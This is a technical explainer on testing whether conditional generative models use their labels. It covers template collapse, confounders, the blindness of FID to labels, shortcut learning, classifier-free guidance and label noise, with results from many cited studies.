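# Testing whether a conditional generative model uses its labels

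## Conditional generators, labels and the average output

A conditional generator is a model that takes a label as input and produces data to fit it. The label might name a class of image, a drug, a speaker or an experimental task. A richer input, such as a sentence or another signal, is more often called a "condition". Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, built an early example for handwritten digits. Their generator took random numbers and a label from 0 to 9 and returned an image. A second network, the discriminator, also received the label and learned to distinguish generated images from real ones. Zhuang, Schwing and Koyejo (2019), in *FMRI data augmentation via synthesis*, applied the method to brain imaging. Their generator took labels such as "visual, right hand" and produced three-dimensional images of brain activity.

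Such a model can produce convincing data while making little or no use of the label, and the usual scores may not show it.

### A brain scan from the description of a task

Gijsen, Łukomski and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching with In-Context Priors for Out-of-Distribution Brain Dynamics*, built PINC-Flow, a model that generates functional MRI recordings, which measure neural activity indirectly. For each second of the recording, the model receives a short description of what the person sees, is told to do and does in response. A description might say that the person sees photos of human faces, is told to choose the most attractive and presses a button with the right thumb. The model starts from random noise and generates 16 seconds of activity in 400 regions of the cortex.

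The test used tasks absent from the training data. The researchers estimated a map of how strongly each region responds to a given event from each generated recording and from the matching real one, then computed the Pearson correlation between the two maps. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of values rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. It does not depend on the overall level or scale of the values.

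On 17 event maps from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of scans, the average correlation was 0.601. Without the task description, it fell only to 0.435. That is still well above two of the simpler methods the study used as baselines, even though both used the description. Predicting the map directly from the text reached 0.280, and retrieving the map of a similar task from the training data reached 0.295.

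Removing the description had a large effect on contrasts (the differences between the maps of two events), cutting the correlation from 0.346 to 0.039. Gijsen and colleagues attribute the high correlation for single events without a description to "prototypical visual task activations", which the model produces when it has no description. Some events in this collection involve rapidly changing pictures, so a generic map of brain activity during a visual task resembles their maps fairly well. Subtracting one map from another removes what they have in common, so the generic map no longer helps. On a second collection, with 191 event maps from a much wider range of tasks, the generic map did not help even for single events. The average correlation was 0.000 without a description and 0.418 with one.

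The generic image is close to a template, which is an average output that resembles every real example because it contains what they share. In the failure called template collapse, a generator returns nearly the same template whatever label it receives. The contrasts show that PINC-Flow does use its descriptions.

### What a generator should learn

The target of a conditional generator is p(x | c), the distribution of the data x given the label c. It has to be a distribution because many different examples fit one label. *Conditional Generative Models*, a chapter of a computer vision textbook, gives the example of colouring a black-and-white photograph of a shirt that comes in teal or pink. A model that minimises squared error predicts the mean of the two colours, which is grey, and the shirt does not come in grey. A conditional generator should return teal about half of the time and pink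 the other half.

*ConTSG-Bench* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for generated time series, divides this target into realism and faithfulness to the condition. It scores the two separately because a model may generate plausible series unrelated to the condition, or series that match the condition but that no real process would produce.

A little notation makes it possible to state how much of the label reaches the output. Write a real example with label c as

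x = m + s_c + e

Here m is the part that all labels share, s_c is the part specific to label c, and e is noise, which covers both measurement error and the natural differences among examples with the same label. The specific parts average to zero over the labels, since anything they had in common would belong to m. Let V(m) and V(s) be the variances of the two parts across the measured points, which may be brain regions, moments in time or genes. If the two parts are uncorrelated, and the specific parts are of similar size for every label, then the share of the noise-free variance that lies in m is

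ρ = V(m) / (V(m) + V(s))

A shared pattern with four times the variance of the specific one gives a ρ (rho) of 0.8. The generator's output for label c, averaged over its random draws, is

m + β·s_c

The generator ignores the label when β (beta) is 0 and uses it fully when β is 1. β describes the generator, unlike ρ, which describes the data. When ρ is larger, a template matches real examples better, and less training error remains that using the label could remove.

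Using a single β is a simplification that cannot describe two ways a real generator may behave. It may reproduce the specific part for some labels but not others, or its outputs may differ between labels in ways that match nothing in the real data.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

With β at 0 and little variation between draws, the generator returns one template for every label. This template collapse removes the differences between labels. It differs from the better-known mode collapse, in which the generator returns similar data for many different random inputs. Mode collapse reduces variety within a label. A digit generator with mode collapse can still return a 7 whenever the label is 7, but it is always the same 7.

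A generator can also ignore its label and still return varied, realistic data. In effect it picks a label k at random and returns m + s_k + e, a realistic example whose class is unrelated to the requested one. Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, found a nearly pure case on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An image classifier recognised the requested class in 69.5 per cent of the images from one model, CGAN, but in only 11.3 per cent of those from another, SGAN, where chance would give 10 per cent. Twenty people then rated the images from 1 to 10. They rated the two models similarly for diversity (7.5 for CGAN and 7.2 for SGAN) but very differently for the match with the requested class (7.0 and 2.5), though they also rated SGAN's images lower for quality.

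Many working models probably use the label weakly, with β between 0 and 1. *GPT2MEG* (Csaky, van Es and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator on magnetoencephalography, recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, from people looking at 118 different images. A classifier trained only on generated trials, 60 per image, identified the image behind a real trial 4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.85 per cent for guessing and 17.6 per cent for a classifier trained on 20 real trials per image. The generated trials therefore contained a little information specific to the images.

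Small differences between outputs do not prove a low β, however, because the real differences may be small too. Dumbre and Dube (2026), in *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse*, studied models that predict how a detector will record a jet, a spray of particles, from the properties of the particle that started it. They estimate that even the best possible use of this condition improves on a prediction made without it by only 3.5 per cent for the jet's momentum and 1.3 per cent for one of its angles. Both of their models come close to that limit, so the weak dependence of their outputs on the condition is correct.

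The remaining outcome is the hardest to recognise because the output does change with the label, perhaps strongly. A confounder is a variable, such as scanner, batch or subject, that varies with the label and can stand in for it. Suppose a laboratory recorded all its memory tasks on one scanner and all its motor tasks on another. Every memory recording then also contains the first scanner's signature u, so x = m + s_c + u + e, and a generator that has learned the data perfectly will return s_c + u for every memory label. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) attributes the problem to the training target, because standard methods approximate the joint distribution of condition and output, including its spurious correlations.

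*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, 2022) notes that changing one attribute on its own becomes harder as confounding grows. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the extreme case, where attributes occur only in fixed combinations, the data can't show which attribute accounts for a change. When confounding is milder, careful pairing of training examples helps. *PerturbBridge* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) generates microscope images of cells after a drug treatment or a gene disruption, and in training it pairs each treated image with an untreated one from the same batch or plate.

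### Why realism scores can miss all four

The most common realism score for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It takes the features that a pretrained image classifier computes for the real and the generated images, summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures the distance between the two summaries:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

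Lower is better. All images go in together, and the labels appear nowhere in the formula.

Suppose the data have the form m + s_c + e, the features are the measured values themselves, and the generator adds noise like the real noise. The real data have mean m and covariance S + E, where S comes from the differences between labels and E from the noise. The generated data have the same mean and covariance β²S + E. Even at β = 0, only S is missing, so FID stays low as long as S is small compared with E. A generator that returned the identical output every time would also lose E, and its FID would be poor. Realistic output with random labels has mean m and covariance S + E, exactly as in the real data, so the random labels do not raise FID. Reproducing a confounder's effect does not raise it either, since the real data contain that effect too.

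Experiments support this. Benny and colleagues permuted the labels of a growing share of digit images until every label was random, and FID did not change. DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, swapped conditions between pairs of synthetic images in 30 per cent of a set, so that a shape was some distance from its requested position. FID stayed constant however large the distance. On CIFAR10, the SGAN model, whose classes were nearly random, had an FID of 4.46, compared with 4.31 for CGAN.

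Computing FID within each class and averaging does separate those two models, at 17.07 against 7.14. But Yang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that even computing FID for each condition does not establish that generated cells show the right response to a drug. FID also compares only means and covariances, which leave out much of what matters about the images. In *What FID Hides* (2026), a set of images optimised to match these statistics got a better FID than its comparison set, although the images were visual noise.

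Other pooled comparisons share the weakness. Dumbre and Dube compared histograms of generated and real jets, pooled over all events. A procedure that draws outcomes at random, without access to the condition, beat one of their trained models on all four measured quantities, even though that model made nearly the best possible use of the condition. The random procedure's divergence from the real histogram was 3.65 to 22.39 times smaller than the model's. These ratios are large partly because the random procedure's divergence is close to zero.

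### The question as a causal one

The test should check whether changing only the label, with the random numbers z from which generation starts held fixed, changes the output in the way the real data change. If g(c, z) is the output for label c, then g(c′, z) − g(c, z) should on average equal s_c′ − s_c. In the notation above, this average difference equals β(s_c′ − s_c), and a confounder adds an unwanted term.

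Anyone who runs the model can set the label at will, so its effect on the output can be tested directly. Whether one can also learn how the real data would change depends on how they were collected. Research on counterfactual images, which show the same subject with one attribute altered, makes the same distinction. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) measures "effectiveness" by having a separate model predict the altered attribute from the new image and comparing the prediction with the requested value. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) alters one variable at a time in medical images and also checks that its causes stay the same. The true causal effects are unknown for such images, so neither check can confirm that a real patient would show the same change.

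Tests of label use rely mainly on controls and permutations. A control is a second run that differs from the first only in the ingredient under test, so a difference in score has only one candidate cause. A permutation randomly reassigns the existing labels to the examples, so each label occurs as often as before but no longer carries information about its example. Csaky and colleagues used both to test whether their model had learned more than "a stereotyped temporal template", training one copy on permuted labels and another with a single label for all trials. The correlation between the average generated brain response and the real one was 74 per cent for the full model, 44 per cent with permuted labels and 56 per cent with the single label.

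The simplest tests re-examine the correlation score by measuring how well a template scores, how similar the outputs for different labels are, and how much of the match remains after removing the average over labels. Constant-label controls and label-free baselines withhold the information in the label. Label shuffling supplies wrong labels, either to a trained model during generation or to a new copy of the model during training.

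## Shortcut learning in general

A generator can score well while returning much the same output for every label. This is one case of a problem that researchers have studied mostly in classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its usual name, shortcut learning, and defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use.

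In a small experiment, a network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matched shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape.

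At least three rules fit the training pictures: the object's shape, its position and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A test set with the same layout cannot distinguish these rules, because all three give the right answer there. Most people would call shape the intended cue, but nothing in the training pictures favours it. A shortcut differs from ordinary overfitting because a model with a shortcut fails only when its cue and the intended cue give different answers, whereas an overfitted model fails on new data of the same kind as its training data.

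Geirhos and colleagues collected many earlier cases. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. The hospital was a confounder, like the scanner in the earlier example of memory and motor tasks.

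### What makes a shortcut attractive

A cue can serve as a shortcut only if it accompanies the right answer in most training examples. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) varied how strongly a confounder correlated with the diagnosis in the training images, and found that the models' reliance on the confounder depended on the strength of that correlation.

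A model may, however, prefer a less reliable cue that is easier to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call a cue's reliability its predictivity and its ease of extraction its availability. They built artificial data with two cues and made one more available by amplifying it in the input. The intended cue indicated the right class 90 per cent of the time. The shortcut did so only 85 per cent of the time, but when it was 64 times stronger, networks used it more than the best possible classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In images where the colours of a circle and a square carried the two cues, a standard image network also favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was less reliable.

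The training loss may also fail to discourage the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it finds a simple predictor. If that predictor is right on every training example, a better rule can't reduce the training error any further.

### An experiment with moving digits

Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) separated these conditions in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, a study of models that produce sound from video. In one experiment, a handwritten digit moves across the frame in one of eight directions, and the sound depends on the direction, not on which digit it is. The digit's starting position is random, so a model must compare frames to find the direction. Each clip also has a colour, visible in every frame. Each direction has its own colour in training, but the colour is independent of the direction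 in the shifted test.

A "direct" model, trained only to predict the sound, got the direction right in every shifted clip (an accuracy of 1.00) when the digit travelled far and the frames were clean. Xu and colleagues then shortened the movement and added noise to the frames. The direct model still scored 1.00 with the training colours, but only 0.21 with independent colours. A rule based on colour alone would score 0.125, since colour and direction agree by chance in one clip out of eight, so the model was making at most weak use of motion.

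The remedy was a second term in the loss. Write f(v) for the predicted sound of clip v, a for the true sound, and v′ for the same clip, with the same movement, in a random colour. The loss, averaged over clips and colours, is

L = ‖f(v) − a‖² + λ‖f(v) − f(v′)‖²

The first term rewards predicting the right sound. The second penalises any change in the predicted sound when only the colour changes, and λ sets its weight. Xu and colleagues call this a counterfactual objective because v′ shows what the clip would have looked like in another colour. The model trained with this objective scored 0.995 on the shifted clips with hard motion.

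The first term alone is not enough. Let μ(d) be the average sound for direction d. The intended rule finds d from the movement and returns μ(d). The shortcut finds the colour k, takes the direction d(k) that had this colour in training, and returns μ(d(k)). Since d(k) = d in every training clip, the two rules make identical predictions there and have the same training loss. Which rule the model learns then depends on which cue is easier to extract. On the shifted clips, the shortcut's additional error is the average of ‖μ(d(k)) − μ(d)‖².

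The argument requires colour and direction to match perfectly in training. In simpler simulations that used vectors instead of video, Xu and colleagues varied the share of examples in which the shortcut was certain to match. The direct model's error on shifted data was 0.0026 at 95 per cent and 0.1816 at 100 per cent, while its error on familiar data was about 0.001 in both cases. Even at 99 per cent, longer training reduced the error on shifted data from 0.0519 after 400 steps to 0.0015 after 6,000. At 100 per cent, longer training increased that error, and enlarging the network about 400-fold did not help.

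The exact form of the second term mattered little. In the same simulations, training on altered examples paired with their original sounds worked just as well. Both methods require knowing which cues to vary. When four separate cues each determined the event, varying any three of them left the shortcut fully intact.

The researchers repeated the simulation with a true conditional generator, which draws sounds at random given the video features. Its samples matched the event every time on familiar data and 13 per cent of the time on shifted data, where chance is 12.5 per cent. The generator used its condition but followed the wrong part of it, so its outputs on shifted data varied strongly but were still mostly wrong.

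### Separating the cues, or removing one

The general test for a shortcut is to make the two cues disagree and see which one the model follows. Editing the input can sometimes make them disagree. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses an image generator to remove a pacemaker from a chest X-ray, or add one, while changing as little else as possible. It then measures how far a diagnostic classifier's prediction moves. Comparing accuracy between patients with and without pacemakers is easier, but the two groups may differ in other ways that affect the score.

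A test that edits the input needs a control edit for comparison. Xu and colleagues rotated the colours of 24 real videos and gave them to MMAudio, a pretrained model that generates sound from video. The class of the generated sound changed in 54 per cent of cases, but random noise of the same magnitude changed it in 65 per cent. The model was sensitive to disturbances in general, so the experiment could not isolate a specific reliance on colour.

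The alternative is to remove the intended cue and see whether the score drops. Research on language inference made this method well known. In that task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A partial-input baseline is a new model trained and tested on only part of the input. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained one on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, it was right 69.0 per cent of the time, against 34.3 per cent for always giving the most common answer. Their method beat that rule on six of the ten datasets they tried. Crowd workers had written SNLI's hypotheses to fit a requested answer, and some of the words they used made that answer predictable.

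A low score on such a baseline does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with a dataset in which they copied each hypothesis three times, once for each possible answer, and replaced the premise with the answer itself. A model that reads only the hypothesis can do no better than chance on this dataset, but one that also reads the premise can be right every time without understanding either. They found a milder version of the problem in SNLI, a real dataset. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1 to 74.6 per cent, solving 15 per cent of the examples that a hypothesis-only model got wrong.

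A high score from a partial-input model does not show that a model given the full input relies on the shortcut. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a partial-input model had answered correctly and edited the context so that the right answer changed. Models trained on the full input could follow the edited context, even when the rest of the input strongly favored the original answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI judges that look for the error in a record of another system's work. It notes that a successful baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that a model uses it. Its test moves one cue within the record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer comes from the cue.

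### Whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

Since a generative model has to reproduce the whole of its data, one might expect it to be less prone to shortcuts than a model that only has to choose a class. Researchers have tested this on classifiers, where the class is the answer and not, as in a conditional generator, part of the input. A discriminative classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of class y given the data x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), just as a conditional generator does, and then chooses the class for which

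p(x | y) · p(y)

is largest, where p(y) is the frequency of the class.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue for generative classifiers over discriminative ones. If a discriminative classifier can recognise most cows by the grass around them, it has little left to learn from those pictures, whereas a generative classifier must still model the cow. On five benchmarks with a shortcut or a change of setting, their generative classifiers beat the discriminative ones on the hardest test data. This is the worst group in two of the benchmarks, usually one in which the shortcut points to the wrong class. On Waterbirds, a set of bird images, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 79.4 per cent, against 32.2 for standard discriminative training. On CivilComments, a test of recognising toxic comments in which mentions of a religion, sex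 or race can act as a shortcut, it was 61.4 per cent, against 53.3. The generative classifier's overall accuracy on CivilComments was lower, at 79.8 per cent against 90.6.

Li and colleagues also found limits to this advantage, using artificial data and two simple linear methods. When the intended cue varied little within each class, the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut. When the intended cue was four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one on both familiar and shifted data. They conclude that generative classifiers rely most on whichever cue is most consistent within a class, which in real data may not be the intended one.

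Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite for text. They object that the generative method in Li and colleagues' simulation assumes the same kind of data that the simulation supplies. They instead trained a generative and a discriminative neural network of nearly equal size, with the same optimiser, on data where the shortcut agreed with the class 90 per cent of the time. The discriminative network did better overall and in the worst group, whatever the amount of data. They then rewrote film reviews so that most positive ones imitated Gen Z slang and most negative ones imitated Shakespeare. With a 90/10 split, a generative classifier based on the language model GPT-2 had nearly zero accuracy in the worst group, while the discriminative model BERT had about 27 per cent. Both were right on about 90 per cent of reviews overall.

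The two studies conflict most directly on CivilComments. With pretrained models, Kasa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 32.8 per cent for the generative classifier and 44.8 per cent for BERT. In their largest model trained from scratch, a variant that reads the comment first and predicts the class as the next word reached 54.0 per cent, against 36.7 per cent for the generative classifier. Li and colleagues had tested much the same variant, but it scored only 35.4 per cent, against 61.4 per cent for their generative classifier.

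Differences in procedure may account for part of this. Li and colleagues selected their models by an accuracy that gives both classes equal weight, while Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives the common class more weight. Neither study tests whether this difference matters. In the later study, the smallest generative model scored zero in the worst group. A simpler explanation than a shortcut is that the model gave every comment the majority class, which would also produce its overall accuracy of 88.6 per cent and its F1 score of 0.833. Together, the results do not support a general advantage for either kind of classifier.

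A conditional generative model can learn everything in x without linking x to the label, and can generate realistic data of every class while ignoring which class the user requested. The argument that a generative model must learn everything in the data therefore gives little reason to think that it uses its labels. If the model ignores its labels, p(x | y) is the same for every y, and a classifier built from the model can do no better than always choosing the most common class. High accuracy in a generative classifier is thus evidence that the underlying generator uses its labels.

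### The template as a shortcut

A template needs no label, and it meets the conditions for a shortcut more fully than grass or colour does. Some cows appear on beaches instead of grass, but every real example contains the shared part m by definition. The model can store m in its parameters, so it doesn't need to extract anything from its input. Unlike the colour rule in the moving-digit experiment, a template leaves some avoidable training error, but little when ρ is large.

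Comparing outputs for two labels separates the cues, as the contrasts between brain maps did for PINC-Flow. Withholding the label is equivalent to a partial-input baseline and has the same limits. A good score without the label doesn't show that the model ignores it. PINC-Flow scored fairly well on single events without its task description, although it uses the description when it has one. A poor score without the label is also inconclusive. If the label varies with the scanner, a prediction made without the label will miss the difference between scanners, while a generator can score better by using the label only to identify which scanner's output to imitate.

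## How training lets a generator ignore its label

How strongly training rewards the use of a label depends on the method and the data. Some methods barely check the label at all.

### Squared error and the overall mean

Suppose a model predicts the data from the label alone, with output f(c), and training minimises the squared error. Write μ_c for the mean of all real examples with label c, which is m + s_c in the notation above. The expected loss is

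E‖x − f(c)‖² = E‖x − μ_c‖² + E‖μ_c − f(c)‖²

The first term comes from the noise e, and no choice of f can reduce it. The second is zero when f(c) = μ_c, so the best prediction is the conditional mean, the average of the examples with that label. This average blurs the differences between examples with the same label, as with the grey shirt, but keeps the differences between labels. With unlimited data, squared error alone would not cause template collapse.

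With only n examples per label, the model can't know μ_c exactly. The average of those examples differs from μ_c by an error with variance V(e)/n, where V(e) is the variance of the noise. The shared part m is easier to estimate because every label contributes to it. Suppose the model takes m as known and moves a fraction b of the way from m to the label's own average. Its expected error at each measured point is

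(1 − b)²·V(s) + b²·V(e)/n

which is smallest at

b = V(s) / (V(s) + V(e)/n)

This b corresponds to β, the degree to which the generator uses its label. If the noise has 20 times the variance of the specific part, the best b is 0.2 with 5 examples per label and 0.83 with 100. With 5 examples, using the label fully (b = 1) would give four times the error of using the template alone. A well-regularised model therefore shrinks its outputs towards the overall mean, which reduces its squared error.

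A model also learns the template faster than it learns the differences between labels. In a simple model whose output is a shared part plus a separate adjustment for each of K equally common labels, every example helps correct the shared part, but only one in K corrects any given adjustment. Under plain gradient descent, the error in the shared part shrinks K + 1 times as fast as the error in the differences between labels, or 101 times as fast with 100 labels. Stopping this simple model early therefore leaves it close to the template. The ratio will differ in a real network.

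### Conditional GANs and mismatched pairs

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator is trained only to make the discriminator accept its output. According to *Conditional Generative Models*, a conditional discriminator can reject a pair of label and output because the output looks synthetic or because it does not match the label. If the discriminator learns to reject only output that looks synthetic, the generator can return realistic data of any class.

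Boulahbal, Voicila and Comport (2021) tested this in *Are conditional GANs explicitly conditional?* using pix2pix, a GAN that can turn a map of labelled regions, such as road and buildings, into a street photograph. They trained it on 2,975 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, then gave the discriminator the 500 validation images, each paired with another image's map. To make sure the discriminator was at its best, they also froze the generator and trained the discriminator further. It still accepted 99.9 per cent of the real photographs with the wrong maps. Feeding the map into the discriminator in other ways did not help.

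The result is striking, but it does not show that the generator ignored its maps. In theory, the best discriminator gives a pair the value

D(c, x) = p(x | c) / (p(x | c) + p_g(x | c))

where p_g is the distribution of the generator's outputs. For a mismatched pair, p(x | c) is close to zero. A generator that ignored c would produce such pairs often, so the best discriminator would learn to reject them. If the generator already respects c, both probabilities are close to zero, and training leaves the discriminator's answer undetermined. The loss of pix2pix also includes the absolute difference between the generated image and the real photograph for the same map, which rewards a match directly. Boulahbal and colleagues themselves ask whether such added terms, and not the discriminator, account for the dependence on the condition.

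Their remedy trains the discriminator on mismatched pairs. For a wrong condition c̃ drawn from another example, the discriminator also maximises

E[log(1 − D(c̃, x))] + E[log(1 − D(c̃, g(c, z)))]

The change rewards the discriminator for rejecting both real and generated data paired with the wrong condition. After the change, the discriminator rejected 91.9 per cent of the real mismatched pairs.

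The new term also improved the generator, though part of the gain was faster learning. After 163,000 training steps, a standard measure of overlap between the requested regions and those recognised in the generated image was 24.46 with the new term and 14.65 without it. After 595,000 steps, the scores were 28.28 with it and 26.41 without it, while real photographs scored 29.6. Ordinary pix2pix therefore eventually followed its maps quite well, even though its discriminator accepted wrong ones. In BigGAN, a GAN that takes a single class label, the new term raised the share of images that a classifier assigned to the requested class from 86.54 to 92.04 per cent on the small photographs of CIFAR10. FID improved only from 6.84 to 6.28.

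### Variational autoencoders with two inputs

Training a conditional variational autoencoder teaches an encoder to compress each real example into a short random code z, and a decoder to reconstruct the example from z and the label. To generate new data, the user draws z at random and supplies a label. *Conditional Generative Models* uses a video of a billiard ball to illustrate how information should be split between z and the condition. The current frame, which is the condition, shows the ball's colour and position, so z needs to carry only its velocity, but training does not guarantee this split.

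The encoder receives the real example, so it can put the class into z as well. The decoder can then reconstruct the example without using the label. When the user later draws z at random, the class comes from z, and the output is realistic but unrelated to the requested label. The loss includes a penalty for information in z, which discourages this duplication. But storing one of K equally common labels can add as little as log K nats (a unit of information) to the penalty, or 2.3 nats for ten classes, which may be a tiny part of the total loss for a large image. The decoder can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring z and returning nearly the same output every time for a given label.

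### Diffusion models, flow models and the null label

A diffusion model learns to recover real data from noisy copies, and generates new data by removing noise in steps, starting from pure noise. Flow matching trains a model to predict the direction from noise to data. Both normally minimise a squared error, so the conditional-mean argument applies at every noise level. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models* (2026), a study of weather prediction, gives the best output as E[x | v, c], the mean of the real data given the noisy copy v and the condition c.

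The noisy copy can itself reveal the class. If both the natural noise e and the added noise are Gaussian, and the added noise has variance σ², the label changes the best output for a given noisy copy by

s_c · σ² / (V(e) + σ²)

The label accounts for almost all of s_c when the added noise is strong and almost none of it when the noise is weak. A nearly clean picture of a horse is recognizable without a label. Training on lightly corrupted data therefore does little to teach the model to use the label, which matters mainly near the start of generation, when the noise is strong.

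The usual way to strengthen the label's effect is classifier-free guidance. During training, a random share of the examples, often about a tenth, has its label replaced by a null label, which stands for no condition. One network thus learns to generate both with and without a label. If F(v, c) is its output for the label and F(v, ∅) its output for the null label, generation uses

F_guided = F(v, ∅) + w·(F(v, c) − F(v, ∅))

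At w = 0 the label has no effect, and at w = 1 the model runs as trained. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference the label makes.

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) proves that, at the start of generation, an ideal model's output for the null label approaches m, the mean of the training data. The output for label c is close to m + β·s_c, so the guided output with weight w is close to m + wβ·s_c. If β is 0.5, a weight of 2 would restore the full difference, and a larger weight would overshoot. If β is 0, the outputs for the null label and label c are identical, so guidance has no effect at any weight.

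Later steps are harder to analyse. For an exact model, the null-label score (the direction in which the data become more probable) is an average of the scores for all labels, each weighted by the probability that the noisy sample belongs to that label, as *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) derives. Once a sample clearly shows the requested class, the outputs for the requested label and the null label agree, so guidance has no effect. Strong guidance can let a model that uses its labels weakly pass a test, so any test result should be reported with the guidance strength w.

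### Why guidance is needed at all

If a diffusion model learned p(x | c) exactly, it would need no guidance. In *MCLR*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this need to the model underusing its labels. When they started from the same noise and changed only the class, the images often kept a similar layout, and the features that distinguish the classes were faint or missing. The shared layout alone is weak evidence, because the noise is supposed to determine whatever the label leaves open. They also computed FID between pairs of classes to measure how well the model separates them, and report that the separation is insufficient.

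They describe the fault with a simple model of leakage, in which the learned distribution is

p_model(x | c) = (1 − η)·p(x | c) + η·p(x)

The mean output for label c is m + (1 − η)·s_c, so β equals 1 − η. A share η of the outputs are ordinary examples with random labels, but an average over many outputs can't distinguish this leakage from a weakening of the label's effect on every output. Li, Jia and colleagues expect the errors of real models to be more complex.

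Their remedy applies the idea of mismatched pairs to diffusion. Besides fitting the data, the model is trained with an added term that teaches it to give real examples of class c higher probability under the label c than examples of other classes. If the leakage model holds and the strength of this term matches η, fine-tuning recovers p(x | c) exactly. They also prove that the guided output at each noise level is the optimum of a weighted version of their objective, so guidance makes much the same correction during generation that their method makes during training.

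Stoica, Ramanujan and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Flow Matching*, had already used a simpler version. If u is the true direction from noise to the real example, and ũ the direction for another pair of noise and example from the same batch, their loss is

‖F(v, c) − u‖² − λ‖F(v, c) − ũ‖²

with λ = 0.05. The second term pushes the output away from what would suit an unrelated example. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best output lies further from the overall average direction than the conditional mean does, by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), or about 5 per cent. The method therefore makes even a perfect model overshoot slightly, which may help in practice if ordinary models fall short. FID on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, improved by up to 8.9 points. Because FID pools all classes, that gain does not show how much of the improvement came from better use of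 the label.

### Few examples per class

Training with squared error on little data favours the template, but a lack of data can also damage a generator that uses its label. In *Collapse by Conditioning*, Shahbazi, Danelljan and colleagues (2022) trained the same GAN with and without class labels on four small sets of images. On 20 classes of carnivores with 100 images each, FID was 100 with labels and 23 without (lower is better). FID was also higher with labels on the other three sets. With labels, the GAN showed mode collapse, generating images within each class that had the same pose and structure and differed in little but colour. The 2,000 carnivore images were enough to train the GAN without labels, but the labels divided them into groups of 100.

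The order reversed above about 5,000 images in total. Below that size, Shahbazi and colleagues got better FID by introducing the label gradually than by training with or without labels throughout. Their generator receives the random input plus λ_t times the label's representation, where λ_t is 0 for the first 2,000 training steps and rises to 1 by step 4,000. The same factor multiplies the part of the loss that depends on the class. The network first learns what all classes share and then how they differ. A method that starts without the labels especially needs a separate check that the finished generator follows them.

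### Wrong labels in the training data

Label errors affect the match between label and output far more than they affect how the output looks. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained diffusion models on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, replacing some labels with random wrong ones. They lengthened training so that each model saw as many correct labels as it would have without the errors. With half of the labels wrong, the share of CIFAR-10 images that a classifier assigned to the requested class fell from 94.1 to 40.6 per cent, while FID, which is calculated without labels, rose only from 3.49 to 3.62. On CIFAR-100, the share fell from 65.2 to 17.0 per cent and FID rose from 5.38 to 6.28.

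A generator that learned its training data correctly would still show much of this fall. If half the images labelled "horse" show something else, a generator that reproduces its training pairs will return something else half the time when asked for a horse. Allowing for the classifier's errors, exact reproduction would give about 47 per cent agreement on CIFAR-10 and 33 per cent on CIFAR-100. The observed figures are lower, so the models also lost some of the information that remained in the labels. An image classifier trained on the same kind of corrupted CIFAR-10 labels still reached 85.4 per cent, because it needs only the most common label for each kind of image, whereas the generator has to reproduce the whole distribution, including the errors.

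In the notation above, if a share r of the labels is wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes, a generator that fits the training pairs perfectly has

β = 1 − r·K/(K − 1)

For ten classes, β is 0.44 when half of the labels are wrong and 0.11 when 80 per cent are.

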